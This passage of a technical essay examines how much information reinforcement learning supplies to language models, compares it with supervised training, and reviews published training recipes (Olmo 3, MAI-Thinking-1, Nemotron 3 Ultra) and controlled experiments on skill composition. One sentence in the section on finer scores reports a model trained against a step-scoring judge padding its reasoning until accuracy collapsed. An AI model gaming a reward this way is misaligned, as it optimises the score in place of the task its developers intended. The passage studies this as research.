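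Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He assumes the model has a trillion parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens of text, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. This overestimates how much GPT-4 could learn, because a network can't fill all its storage with learned information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could store only about 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times Ord's figure for RL.

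Thinking Machines Lab also sketches a proof of the limit for policy gradients, the RL method behind GRPO. Each update multiplies a long vector, the gradient of the response's log-probability, by one number, the advantage. The vector depends only on the model and the response it wrote, so the check affects the update only through the advantage. The update therefore can't hold more information about what the check rewards than the advantage does, even if the vector has billions of entries.

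Even one bit per response can be an overestimate. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, points out that the scores within a group carry overlapping information. Suppose eight responses to "What is 17 x 24?" each end in one of four numbers (408, 398, 418 or 68). Responses with the same final number must get the same score, so the eight scores can only show which of the four numbers is right, or that none is. Those five possibilities carry at most about 2.3 bits in total, compared with eight bits at one bit per response.

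At one bit per response, the RL run that produced R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, but it raised the model's AIME score fivefold.

### A test with small adapters

If RL supplies so little information, a model should need few adjustable parameters to absorb it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, determines the number of trained parameters. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the corrections for Llama-3.1-8B have 3 million parameters in total. RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each supplies at most 320,000 bits, so even rank 1 should provide more than enough capacity.

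The prediction held. On two sets of mathematics problems, RL with rank-1 adapters did as well as RL that trained every parameter. In SFT, small adapters kept up at first but fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, weakens this evidence. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one RL algorithm and three kinds of reward: a score for the final answer, a score for each reasoning step, and a score for each token from a stronger teacher model. If the amount of information determined the adapter size needed, the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters, but rank 1 matched full training with all three. The runs were short, at 1,600 responses each, and the teacher's scores raised accuracy by only about five points, so the adapters may have had little to store. Still, if rank 1 is enough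 for a score on every token, its success with one score per response can't show that RL supplies few bits.

### Why RL needs a model that already succeeds

The arithmetic does show when grading is useful. Suppose a question has one right answer, and compare a model that sees the answer with a model that makes one attempt and gets a pass or fail:

| Chance that the model gives the answer | Bits from seeing it | Average bits from one graded attempt |
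|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 20 | 0.00002 |

Showing a model the correct answer gives it the most information when it would rarely have found that answer itself. Graded attempts give it the least information in that case, and none if its success rate is zero.

RL therefore couldn't train a language model from scratch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model would guess a particular next token about once in 100,000 attempts and a particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁵⁰. Prediction supplies the right token every time, which is one reason to put it first. Mid-training is valuable partly because it raises the success rate at which RL starts. If it raises that rate from 0.1% to 10% on a set of problems, each response in a later RL run carries about 40 times as much information.

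RL may do more than sharpen what a model can already do, because it needs successes on only some of its training problems. A model that practises on problems it solves one time in five may improve at steps that harder problems share, and then begin to solve the harder problems too.

### Finer scores and rare successes

One reply to the argument is that the limit applies to single pass-or-fail scores, not to RL in general. Thinking Machines Lab agrees, and cites RL methods that also train a model to predict how its environment will respond. A score with 16 levels can carry 4 bits. *sft v rl* shows that scoring each token pass or fail can carry one bit per token.

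Extra scores are useful only if they measure the right thing. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a very fine-grained score for partial success. In Gernitis's experiment, a learned judge scored each reasoning step without knowing the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of about 48%. The model then wrote more and more steps until it ran out of room before answering, and accuracy fell to zero, whatever the size of the adapter.

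Another reply, which Rishabh Agarwal made in an exchange recorded in *sft v rl*, is that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than a bit confirming a one-in-ten solution. The figures in the table support this, since the rarer success gives 20 bits and the more common one 3.3. But the model needs about a million attempts to find the rarer solution, so the average information per attempt is still tiny. If an expert writes the solution down, the model doesn't have to search for it. Methods such as MaxRL give more weight to successes on hard questions, but they can't produce the first success.

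### Whether the bits concern the task

The count also treats every bit as equally useful. Most of the 29,000 bits in a long worked solution concern its wording, its layout and which of several good methods the author chose. A check supplies at most one bit, but that bit indicates whether the answer is right. On this view, RL has the better signal-to-noise ratio for the task and can improve a model quickly with very little information.

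Ord accepts part of this, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. He attributes RL's success to the concentration of its few bits on a narrow range of tasks. Pre-training, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, and each larger GPT model had abilities that surprised its makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from scaling up RL.

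The results from Gernitis fit the signal-to-noise reply. After the same number of training steps, models trained with one correctness score per response solved 52% of the test problems, compared with 43% for models trained with a teacher's score on every token. The setup may have favoured the first group, though, because it cut responses off at 1,536 tokens, while the teacher's own responses averaged about 3,200.

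A stronger version of the reply also applies to SFT on a model's own correct responses, which scores every token too. If scores on irrelevant tokens drown out the useful bit, repeated rounds of this SFT should do worse than RL on the same problems.

The loss functions give a reason to doubt this. When a model trains on text it wrote, its incidental choices already occur about as often as it predicts, so the training steps on those choices cancel on average. These steps still add noise, but RL has the same problem because it applies its score to the same tokens. The method also doesn't receive thousands of extra bits, because the only outside information is which responses passed.

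Experiments mostly contradict the prediction too. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on a model's own correct responses was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They found that GRPO's main advantage came from dropping questions on which every response was wrong. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reviews other comparisons, including one in which a repeated, filtered form of SFT that also used the wrong responses performed about as well as GRPO.

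SFT on a model's own successes showed weaknesses in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and in *DeepSeekMath*, but these were more likely caused by missing negative examples and stale samples than by irrelevant tokens. The signal-to-noise reply is strongest for text by other writers, whose incidental choices differ from the model's own. The training steps on those choices don't cancel out, and training changes the model's habits as well as its answers.

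### Coverage

If RL depends on a base model's occasional successes, developers need to know how often the model succeeds, and its prediction loss can be a poor guide to that. Suppose two models face the same ten questions, each with only one acceptable response. Model A gives that response a probability of 50% on every question. Model B gives it 100% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth.

| Model | Average loss per response (nats) | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
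|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 50% | almost 100% |
| B | 0.691 | 90% | 91% |

A is the better starting point for RL, even though the losses are almost equal and B does much better on a single attempt. With 16 responses per question, A will almost always produce some correct ones to learn from, while B will hardly ever produce a correct one for its tenth question.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that separates the two models. They call it the coverage profile:

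Cov(N) = the chance that P_data(y) / P_model(y) ≥ N

Here y is a response drawn from the source of the training data, so Cov(N) is the share of the source's responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. A lower Cov(N) is better. In the example, the source always writes the acceptable response, so Cov(100) is zero for model A and 10% for model B.

Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the best one. The paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. The source must also contain good responses. If only a tenth of its responses are correct, the guarantee becomes about ten times weaker.

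A low loss does guarantee some coverage, through the inequality

Cov(N) ≤ KL(data‖model) / (ln N − 1)

For models A and B, this gives a limit of about 19% at N = 100, which is true but not very informative. The inequality is almost useless for long responses, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. If the divergence reaches 20 nats for a whole response, the inequality rules nothing out until N exceeds a billion.

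More encouragingly, the paper's main theorem shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even where the KL divergence stays large. If a model gives a training text less than 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that text is at least log N higher than it would be with the true probability, so a model that misses many texts can't be the best fit to the data. But a rare response can greatly increase the KL divergence with little effect on coverage. For example, if a response makes up 0.1% of the source's output and never appears in the training data, the fitted model may give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but coverage worsens by only 0.1 percentage points.

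The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data source exactly, and that post-training uses the same kinds of prompt as pre-training. The experiments used a small artificial graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Both predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was therefore a worse choice for repeated sampling.

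Developers can rarely compute coverage, because they don't know the true probabilities of the source's responses. Where a checker exists, they can measure pass@N directly. The paper's proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-N, so it leaves open what RL strictly requires. Unlike best-of-N, RL updates the model, so progress on one problem can make another solvable.

### How much information adaptation needs

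Whether RL supplies too few bits depends on how many a model needs. The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that it needs few. Zhou and colleagues supported the hypothesis with LIMA, a pre-trained model that became good at following instructions after SFT on 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues made the hypothesis measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

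They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a pre-trained model for free, its length measures how much information someone has to add to the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for three kinds of short program. The first contains a prompt. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The examples are compressed using the model's own predictions, so an example the model already predicts well takes up few bits. The third contains the weights of a LoRA adapter.

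Before adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet photograph, raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 499-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

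With random weights, Olmo 3 7B scored no higher than 1.1% on GSM8K with any program the researchers tried. After pre-training, the best program raised the score to 67.6%, but it was about 625 kilobytes long. After post-training, increasing the program's size beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. By this measure, pre-training makes a high score possible, and post-training reduces the size of the program needed to reach it.

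The measurements are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist. The post-training data for these models included the training data for GSM8K, which could explain part of the drop in program length. In most of the experiments, the pre-trained models came from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training, so some of the effect attributed to post-training may come from mid-training.

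A model can need little information to reach a good score but much more to reach the best possible one. Raghavendra and colleagues objected to the hypothesis because reasoning kept improving as they added examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. Their largest programs barely improved on the 78.4%, which suggests that the remaining problems may need far more information.

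Program lengths in this range are similar to the amount of information RL can supply. The 320,000 bits in the example from Thinking Machines Lab come to 40 kilobytes, and the limit for R1-Zero was 0.7 megabytes. The program lengths and the RL figures are all upper bounds, and the tasks differ. But the comparison makes it much less puzzling that a signal with so little information can have such large effects.

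### Eliciting and teaching

A short program could mean that the model already had the ability and training only brought it out. To test this, researchers need to separate information that helps on new examples from mere surprise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do so with a subtraction:

excess description length = total loss on n training examples, each when first seen − n × final loss on new examples

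If four examples take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.1 bits to encode, and new ones take 1 bit each with the trained model, the excess is 7.6 − 4 = 3.6 bits. If the labels are coin tosses, every example takes 1 bit both before and after training, so the excess is zero however many examples the model reads. The 29,000 bits in a long text are a total like the 7.6 bits, before the subtraction. They measure the information needed to memorise the text, so they can greatly overstate what the model learns from it about other texts.

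One example can still resolve a lot of uncertainty. If a learner is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules and sees an example that only one of them fits, its uncertainty falls by 10 bits. This is within the limits in the table, because the learner gave that example a chance of only one in 1,024. Pre-training narrows the choice. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

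When training teaches a task with many parts, each new example can help more than the last until the model has seen nearly all the parts. A model that has to see at least one example of each of 50 concepts needs about 225 examples on average if they come at random. When examples only elicit an ability the model already has, the first few produce most of the improvement. Learning an answer format produces a similar early jump, so Donoway and colleagues advise researchers to score only the answer itself.

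*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a few bits from a single example could be enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap.

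These results fit the view that prediction teaches and RL elicits, but "elicit" here means something different from sharpening. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) is tiny next to a model, yet there are 2⁴³⁵⁸ programs of that length, too many to find the right one by random search. A base model could therefore need only 545 bytes of further information to do a task well and still fail every attempt in any practical number of samples. Training that supplied those bytes would count as elicitation when measured in bits, but as expansion when measured by pass@k.

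## What published training recipes show about the stage boundaries

Whether post-training elicits an ability or adds one depends on what the base model had already learned. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers release a finished model without the text it was trained on. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo 3 Think 32B, the larger reasoning model in the family, went through six stages, and the first four used next-token prediction.

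### Olmo 3 up to the base model

The pre-training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, though training of the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion. Web pages make up 76% of the mix, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer pairs and chat examples out of this stage for two reasons. They expected too little of this text to exist to matter among trillions of tokens, and it raises benchmark scores so much that it could have obscured the effects of other sources. Pre-training took about 44 of the 47 days needed to produce the base model.

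Mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as pre-training. Web pages and PDFs fell to about a third of the mix. Code and synthetic mathematics each made up about a fifth, and question-and-answer text made up 14%. The remaining 14% was material normally used in post-training, with 8% step-by-step reasoning traces and 6% instructions with responses. Some of the instruction data came from the SFT set of Tulu 3, so the same examples served as SFT data for one model and mid-training data for another. The team ran this stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the parameters of the two models. The whole process took about a day and a half.

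The long-document stage increased the maximum length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. For the 32B model, this stage used another 100 billion tokens and took about a day. A third of the data was long documents, mostly scientific PDFs, and the rest came from the mid-training mix.

These are the 32B model's average scores after each stage:

| Benchmark group | Pre-training | Mid-training | Long documents |
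|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Questions with written answers | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

The 21-point gain in mathematics is large for a day and a half of training, but the team had chosen the data with these benchmarks in mind. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, they generated 100 similar ones. Other data came from an earlier effort to raise scores on GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark. They did remove text that matched the benchmark questions.

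Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without the post-training material, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Before post-training began, the base model trained with this material scored 48.7 in mathematics, compared with 43.1 without it, and scored one to three points higher in every other group. The test added instructions and reasoning traces together, so it doesn't show which helped more.

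Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. When the mid-training data contained these markers, the base model wrote them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero because the scoring program could no longer find most of the answers. When the same chat layout was written in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. The team left the markers for SFT and separated turns in the mid-training data with blank lines.

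### Olmo 3's post-training

SFT used about 2.25 million examples. Most responses included long reasoning traces, which the team generated with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from other developers. Olmo 3 therefore learned by prediction to imitate reasoning that R1 had developed partly through RL. This stage took about two days, including trials of four learning rates.

Preference training used DPO on up to 200,000 pairs of responses. Qwen3 32B wrote the better response in each pair and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one, so neither came from Olmo 3. In a test on a 7B development model, more SFT on the better responses lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that even the better responses were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from, so it had little to gain by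 copying them.

RL used about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. Programs checked the responses to the first three kinds of prompt, and another language model graded the chat responses. The first run took about five days. After releasing the model, the team continued RL for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Benchmark | SFT | Preference training | RL, first run | RL, extended |
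|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

RL helped most with following precise instructions, which its rewards directly measured. It did little for academic knowledge, and factual recall fell by six points. The table starts at SFT because the team tested the base model on different benchmarks with different settings, so subtracting a base-model score from an SFT score would not measure what SFT added.

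The 32B Instruct model, which answers without a long reasoning trace, scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3% after preference training and 57.9% after RL. Preference training and RL added 50 points to this model but only 12 to the reasoning model, which had already reached 66.2% after SFT. How much a stage adds therefore depends heavily on what the earlier stages have taught, so the gain in one recipe doesn't show what that stage contributes in general.

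### MAI-Thinking-1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Singh presents two other recipes as opposite approaches to choosing a base model's training data. He says Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 excludes text written by language models, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra includes SFT-style examples in pre-training. The developers' own reports support both descriptions, with one qualification.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a reasoning model, states that the company used no synthetic data from language models in pre-training. The report claims only "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content" in the web pages and other sources the company collected. Some model-written text probably remains, since people had been posting it online for years. Microsoft also used language models to clean some documents, but allowed them only to keep or delete passages.

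Code made up 55% of the 30 trillion pre-training tokens, science and mathematics 21%, and web text 15%. Singh compares the web text share with about 85% for GPT-3. The comparison exaggerates the change, because Microsoft counts web pages about mathematics and science under those subjects, not as web text.

Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens, all from the same corpus. Microsoft raised the share of science and mathematics to 35%, kept code at 55% and favoured documents that contain analysis over those that only state facts. It added no reasoning traces, and according to the report, the model had seen none before the later RL began.

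Olmo 3 RL-Zero skipped SFT and preference training and started RL from a base model. That model's mid-training data had already included several billion tokens of reasoning traces, partly to prepare it for RL.

MAI-Thinking-1 reached 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a model can become very good at competition mathematics even if its developer adds no reasoning traces to the earlier stages. The result doesn't show whether adding traces would have made training cheaper or better. Comparing the model with Olmo 3 doesn't show this either, because MAI-Thinking-1 is much larger, with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of which it uses for each token.

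NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) confirms that its 20 trillion tokens of pre-training included synthetic SFT-style data for code, science and general subjects. NVIDIA also generated new questions modelled on the training examples of many public benchmarks, without using the test questions. To measure their effect, it trained an existing base model on a further 100 billion tokens. Adding the questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score barely changed, from 87.6 to 87.9. Some of the GPQA gain may come from practice with the format, since GPQA and many of the new questions are multiple choice.

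Other developers have adopted NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a published dataset whose name refers to both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, describes the dataset as "designed for supervised fine-tuning" and notes that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated the examples. The same dataset makes up about 7% of the training mix listed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

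A base model trained partly on text written by other models still learns by prediction, but RL may have shaped the models that wrote that text. This makes the base model weaker evidence of what prediction can teach without RL.

### Learning-rate annealing

Developers also change the learning rate between phases. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and lowering it towards the end of training is called annealing, decay or cooldown.

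Annealing helps because each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of text, which makes the step's direction partly random. Suppose a parameter's best value is zero, and its measured gradient equals its distance from zero plus a random error of typical size 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter halves its distance from zero in about 7 steps, but then keeps fluctuating by about 0.23 in either direction. With a rate of 0.01, it fluctuates by only about 0.07, but halving the distance takes about 69 steps. Annealing starts with a high rate to approach the best value quickly, then lowers the rate to reduce the fluctuation.

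Olmo 3 and MAI-Thinking-1 were both pre-trained with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve almost from the start, and both ended pre-training at about a tenth of the peak rate. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA instead held the rate steady for the first 15 trillion tokens, then reduced it to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality data at about the point when the rate began to fall.

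Developers have a reason to combine the two changes. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so good data may have more effect there. Contamination may also have more effect there, so the team concentrated on removing benchmark questions from the mid-training data.

Lowering the learning rate (annealing) can raise scores even if the data stays the same, so the change in a score over mid-training reflects both the learning rate and the new data. The Olmo team controlled for this when it compared datasets. In a typical trial, it annealed one checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a checkpoint annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text. In a smaller trial with synthetic reasoning data, the GSM8K score was 26.8, compared with 18.4 with web text alone.

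The team also ran full-length trials of 100 billion tokens on an earlier checkpoint. The model trained on a mix without mathematics, code or reasoning traces scored 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the model trained on the final mix. Most of the mathematics gain from mid-training therefore seems to come from the data.

The best learning-rate schedule for the base model may not be the best one for later RL. Microsoft AI decayed the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, instead of the more common hundredth, because less decay gave better results after RL. This fits the finding on coverage that the checkpoint with the best prediction score can be a worse starting point for later training.

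### Four definitions of mid-training

Liu, Neubig and Xiong define mid-training mainly by its data, and Tu and colleagues mainly by its purpose. Others equate it with the cooldown, the period when the learning rate falls. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, list the cooldown phases of other open models alongside their own mid-training. The name suggests defining it by position, as whatever comes between pre-training and post-training.

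The four definitions pick out very different parts of the same recipes:

| Definition | Olmo 3 32B | MAI-Thinking-1 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| More selective data | 100 billion tokens | 3.55 trillion tokens | Last 5 trillion tokens of pre-training |
| Falling learning rate | Begins early in pre-training | Begins early in pre-training | Last 5 trillion tokens of pre-training |
| Position between the other stages | 200 billion tokens, with long documents | 3.55 trillion tokens | 33 billion tokens of long-document training |
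| Preparation for post-training | 200 billion tokens, with long documents | 3.55 trillion tokens | Includes SFT-style data within pre-training |

Nemotron 3 Ultra had either 33 billion or about 5 trillion tokens of mid-training, depending on how the term is defined. NVIDIA calls the 5 trillion tokens "phase 2" of pre-training, although they serve a similar purpose to Microsoft's mid-training.

Learning-rate decay is a particularly awkward marker for a stage boundary, because a cosine schedule lowers the rate through nearly all of pre-training. In its run, NVIDIA chose when to start the decay partly in response to a fault. After about 16 trillion tokens the training loss began to rise, for reasons the team never found. They went back to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion tokens, found that starting the decay there reduced the problem, and shortened the run to 20 trillion.

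Recipes also differ in when long-document training happens. According to Ettinger and colleagues, it came before mid-training for Llama 3.1, after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and only after supervised fine-tuning for GLM-4.5.

The data definition is the most useful for comparing models because readers can check it against a published data mix. It doesn't give a sharp boundary, though, since developers can change the mix gradually. None of the definitions depends on the training signal, which is next-token prediction before and after the boundary in all three recipes.

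### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

The division of compute between prediction and RL is clearest for Olmo 3. The 47 days of base-model training and 9 days of post-training suggest a ratio of about five to one, but post-training used far fewer processors at a time. Multiplying the reported days by the number of processors gives a better estimate:

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Processor-days |
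|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40,700 |
| Mid-training | 1,500 |
| Long documents | 1,000 |
| SFT, with trials of four learning rates | 1,500 |
| RL, first run | 1,100 |
| RL, extension for Olmo 3.1 | 4,700 |

The figure for the first RL run assumes that it used 224 processors, as the extension did. The table leaves out preference training because Ettinger and colleagues don't give the number of parallel jobs. By these figures, training the base model took about 94% of the compute for the original release, consistent with their statement that it took over 90%. With the extended run included, RL accounts for about 12% of the total.

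In the 32B run, 20 of the 28 machines used for RL generated responses and 8 updated the model. Those 8 spent about three quarters of their time waiting for responses. A unit of compute therefore trains the model on far less text in RL than in pre-training.

Evidence that RL takes a larger share of compute is weaker. Singh cites an interview in which the head of Xiaomi's MiMo team said that pre-training and post-training of the final model used roughly equal compute. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't give RL's share because post-training normally also includes SFT.

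Singh also claims that Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, used more compute for RL than for supervised learning. Cursor's public description groups RL with other additional training, so we can't use it to confirm or refute the claim. These reports make it plausible that post-training compute has grown to rival pre-training compute in some 2026 models, but they don't establish a typical split, and RL is still a small part of Olmo 3's recipe.

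### Classifying training by its objective

Conversations, reasoning traces and long documents can now appear in any stage, so Singh proposes classifying training by learning objective rather than by stage, as either supervised next-token learning or reinforcement learning. Developers would then ask how well supervised learning prepares a model for reinforcement learning, regardless of when each dataset appears in training.

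Singh's scheme describes the recipes better than the stage names do in one important respect. The Tulu 3 examples provide much the same information whether Olmo 3 trains on them in mid-training or another model trains on them in SFT. Singh's scheme classifies both uses as prediction, whereas the stage names separate them according to whether they come before or after the base model is finished.

Some training methods don't fit neatly into either learning from supplied text or learning from a reward. DPO has features of both. Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training includes on-policy distillation from more than ten specialised teacher models, which fits neither category. Some researchers have also used RL objectives in pre-training.

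The stage names also indicate when a model trained on particular data, and therefore at what learning rate and after what other training, none of which the objective specifies. The GSM8K score of zero shows that the same conversations can be harmless in one stage and disruptive in another, depending on whether they contain chat markers.

Order matters in another way for models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra and MAI-Thinking-1, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Singh warns that a sudden change of data late in training can overload some experts and leave others nearly idle. He recommends introducing post-training data early, both to avoid this and to give the model useful skills that RL can combine. Testing whether early exposure causes larger gains from RL requires controlled experiments.

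The term "base model" also remains useful in practice because it identifies the checkpoint that developers release for others to build on and that researchers use as the baseline in before-and-after comparisons.

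## Which stage supplies a skill, in controlled experiments

A released model such as MAI-Thinking-1 can show that a whole recipe works, but not which stage supplied a particular skill. If a model produces correct solutions of an unfamiliar kind after RL, it may still have learned them from undisclosed pre-training text. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) points to the Qwen models, which many RL experiments use although their developer hasn't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pre-training data. Open data like Olmo 3's only partly solves the problem, because nobody can read 5.9 trillion tokens to confirm that a skill is absent, and few people can afford to repeat 47 days of training with one source removed.

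Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch, or teach larger models invented skills that no web page could contain. They then know what the model practised before RL and can change one stage while keeping the others fixed.

### How RL selects a format

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM's solutions are short programs, OpenMathInstruct1's are code in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2's are ordinary prose, so the format of a model's answer shows which set the answer resembles. The researchers then ran RL on GSM8K questions, using PPO and rewarding correct final answers.

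Before RL, the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets mixed their formats. During RL, it began writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs within one pass through the questions, and most of its gain in pass@1 came in the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same final pass@1.

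After RL, models usually answered in the format that had been most accurate before RL, even if another had been more common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and ended up using TinyGSM's. Another model, pre-trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar split, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate. But it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its final accuracy was lower.

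The simplest version of the grading step doesn't predict this failure. If each format had a fixed accuracy and RL changed only the choice between them, the average step on a format's logit would be

step = P(format) × (accuracy of the format − average accuracy)

If each format's accuracy stayed fixed during RL, the most accurate format would always gain. But accuracy does change, and a common format gets more practice, so it may overtake a rarer one that started out more accurate. Zhao and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

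RL also improved a model trained on TinyGSM alone, so it did more than choose between formats. After RL on GSM8K questions, the billion-parameter model trained on all three sets went from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test. The models that improved most had seen similar problems in pre-training, so RL may still have only amplified existing skills. But on recent AIME problems, pass@1 hardly changed while pass@64 rose, a pattern that sharpening alone would not produce.

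### Combining two known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RL on a skill they could separate from its parts. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another deletes vowels and would turn "tihes" into "ths". A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on.

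Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved Level 1 problems with the function definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and ran SFT on the result, so the model had to learn what each function name meant. The prompts in the next stage gave only the names. The test problems combined functions that did not appear in that stage.

| Second stage of training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
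|---|---|---|
| RL on Level 1 | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Repeated SFT on own correct Level 2 responses | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

RL on Level 2 problems also raised accuracy at Level 4 from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at once. At Level 5, a model trained with RL on Levels 1 and 2 led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. This widening gap suggests that RL expanded the range of problems the model could solve, at least within 1,024 attempts. On Levels 1 and 2, which the starting model could often solve given enough attempts, the gap shrank with more attempts.

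Before RL, more than half of the failures on Level 3 came from ignoring that the functions were combined, for example by analysing only one of them. After RL on Level 2, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

The benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through SFT solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included combined functions raised it to 35%. A model given the same RL on strings but no SFT on Countdown failed completely.

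These results show that RL can teach a model to combine functions it learned separately, but not that the model first learned the idea of combining functions from RL. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code, and it solved about 5% of the Level 3 problems before RL. The SFT runs also differed from the RL runs in more than the loss, because they used a higher learning rate, discarded wrong responses and collected new responses only between rounds.

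### When a model never combines its skills

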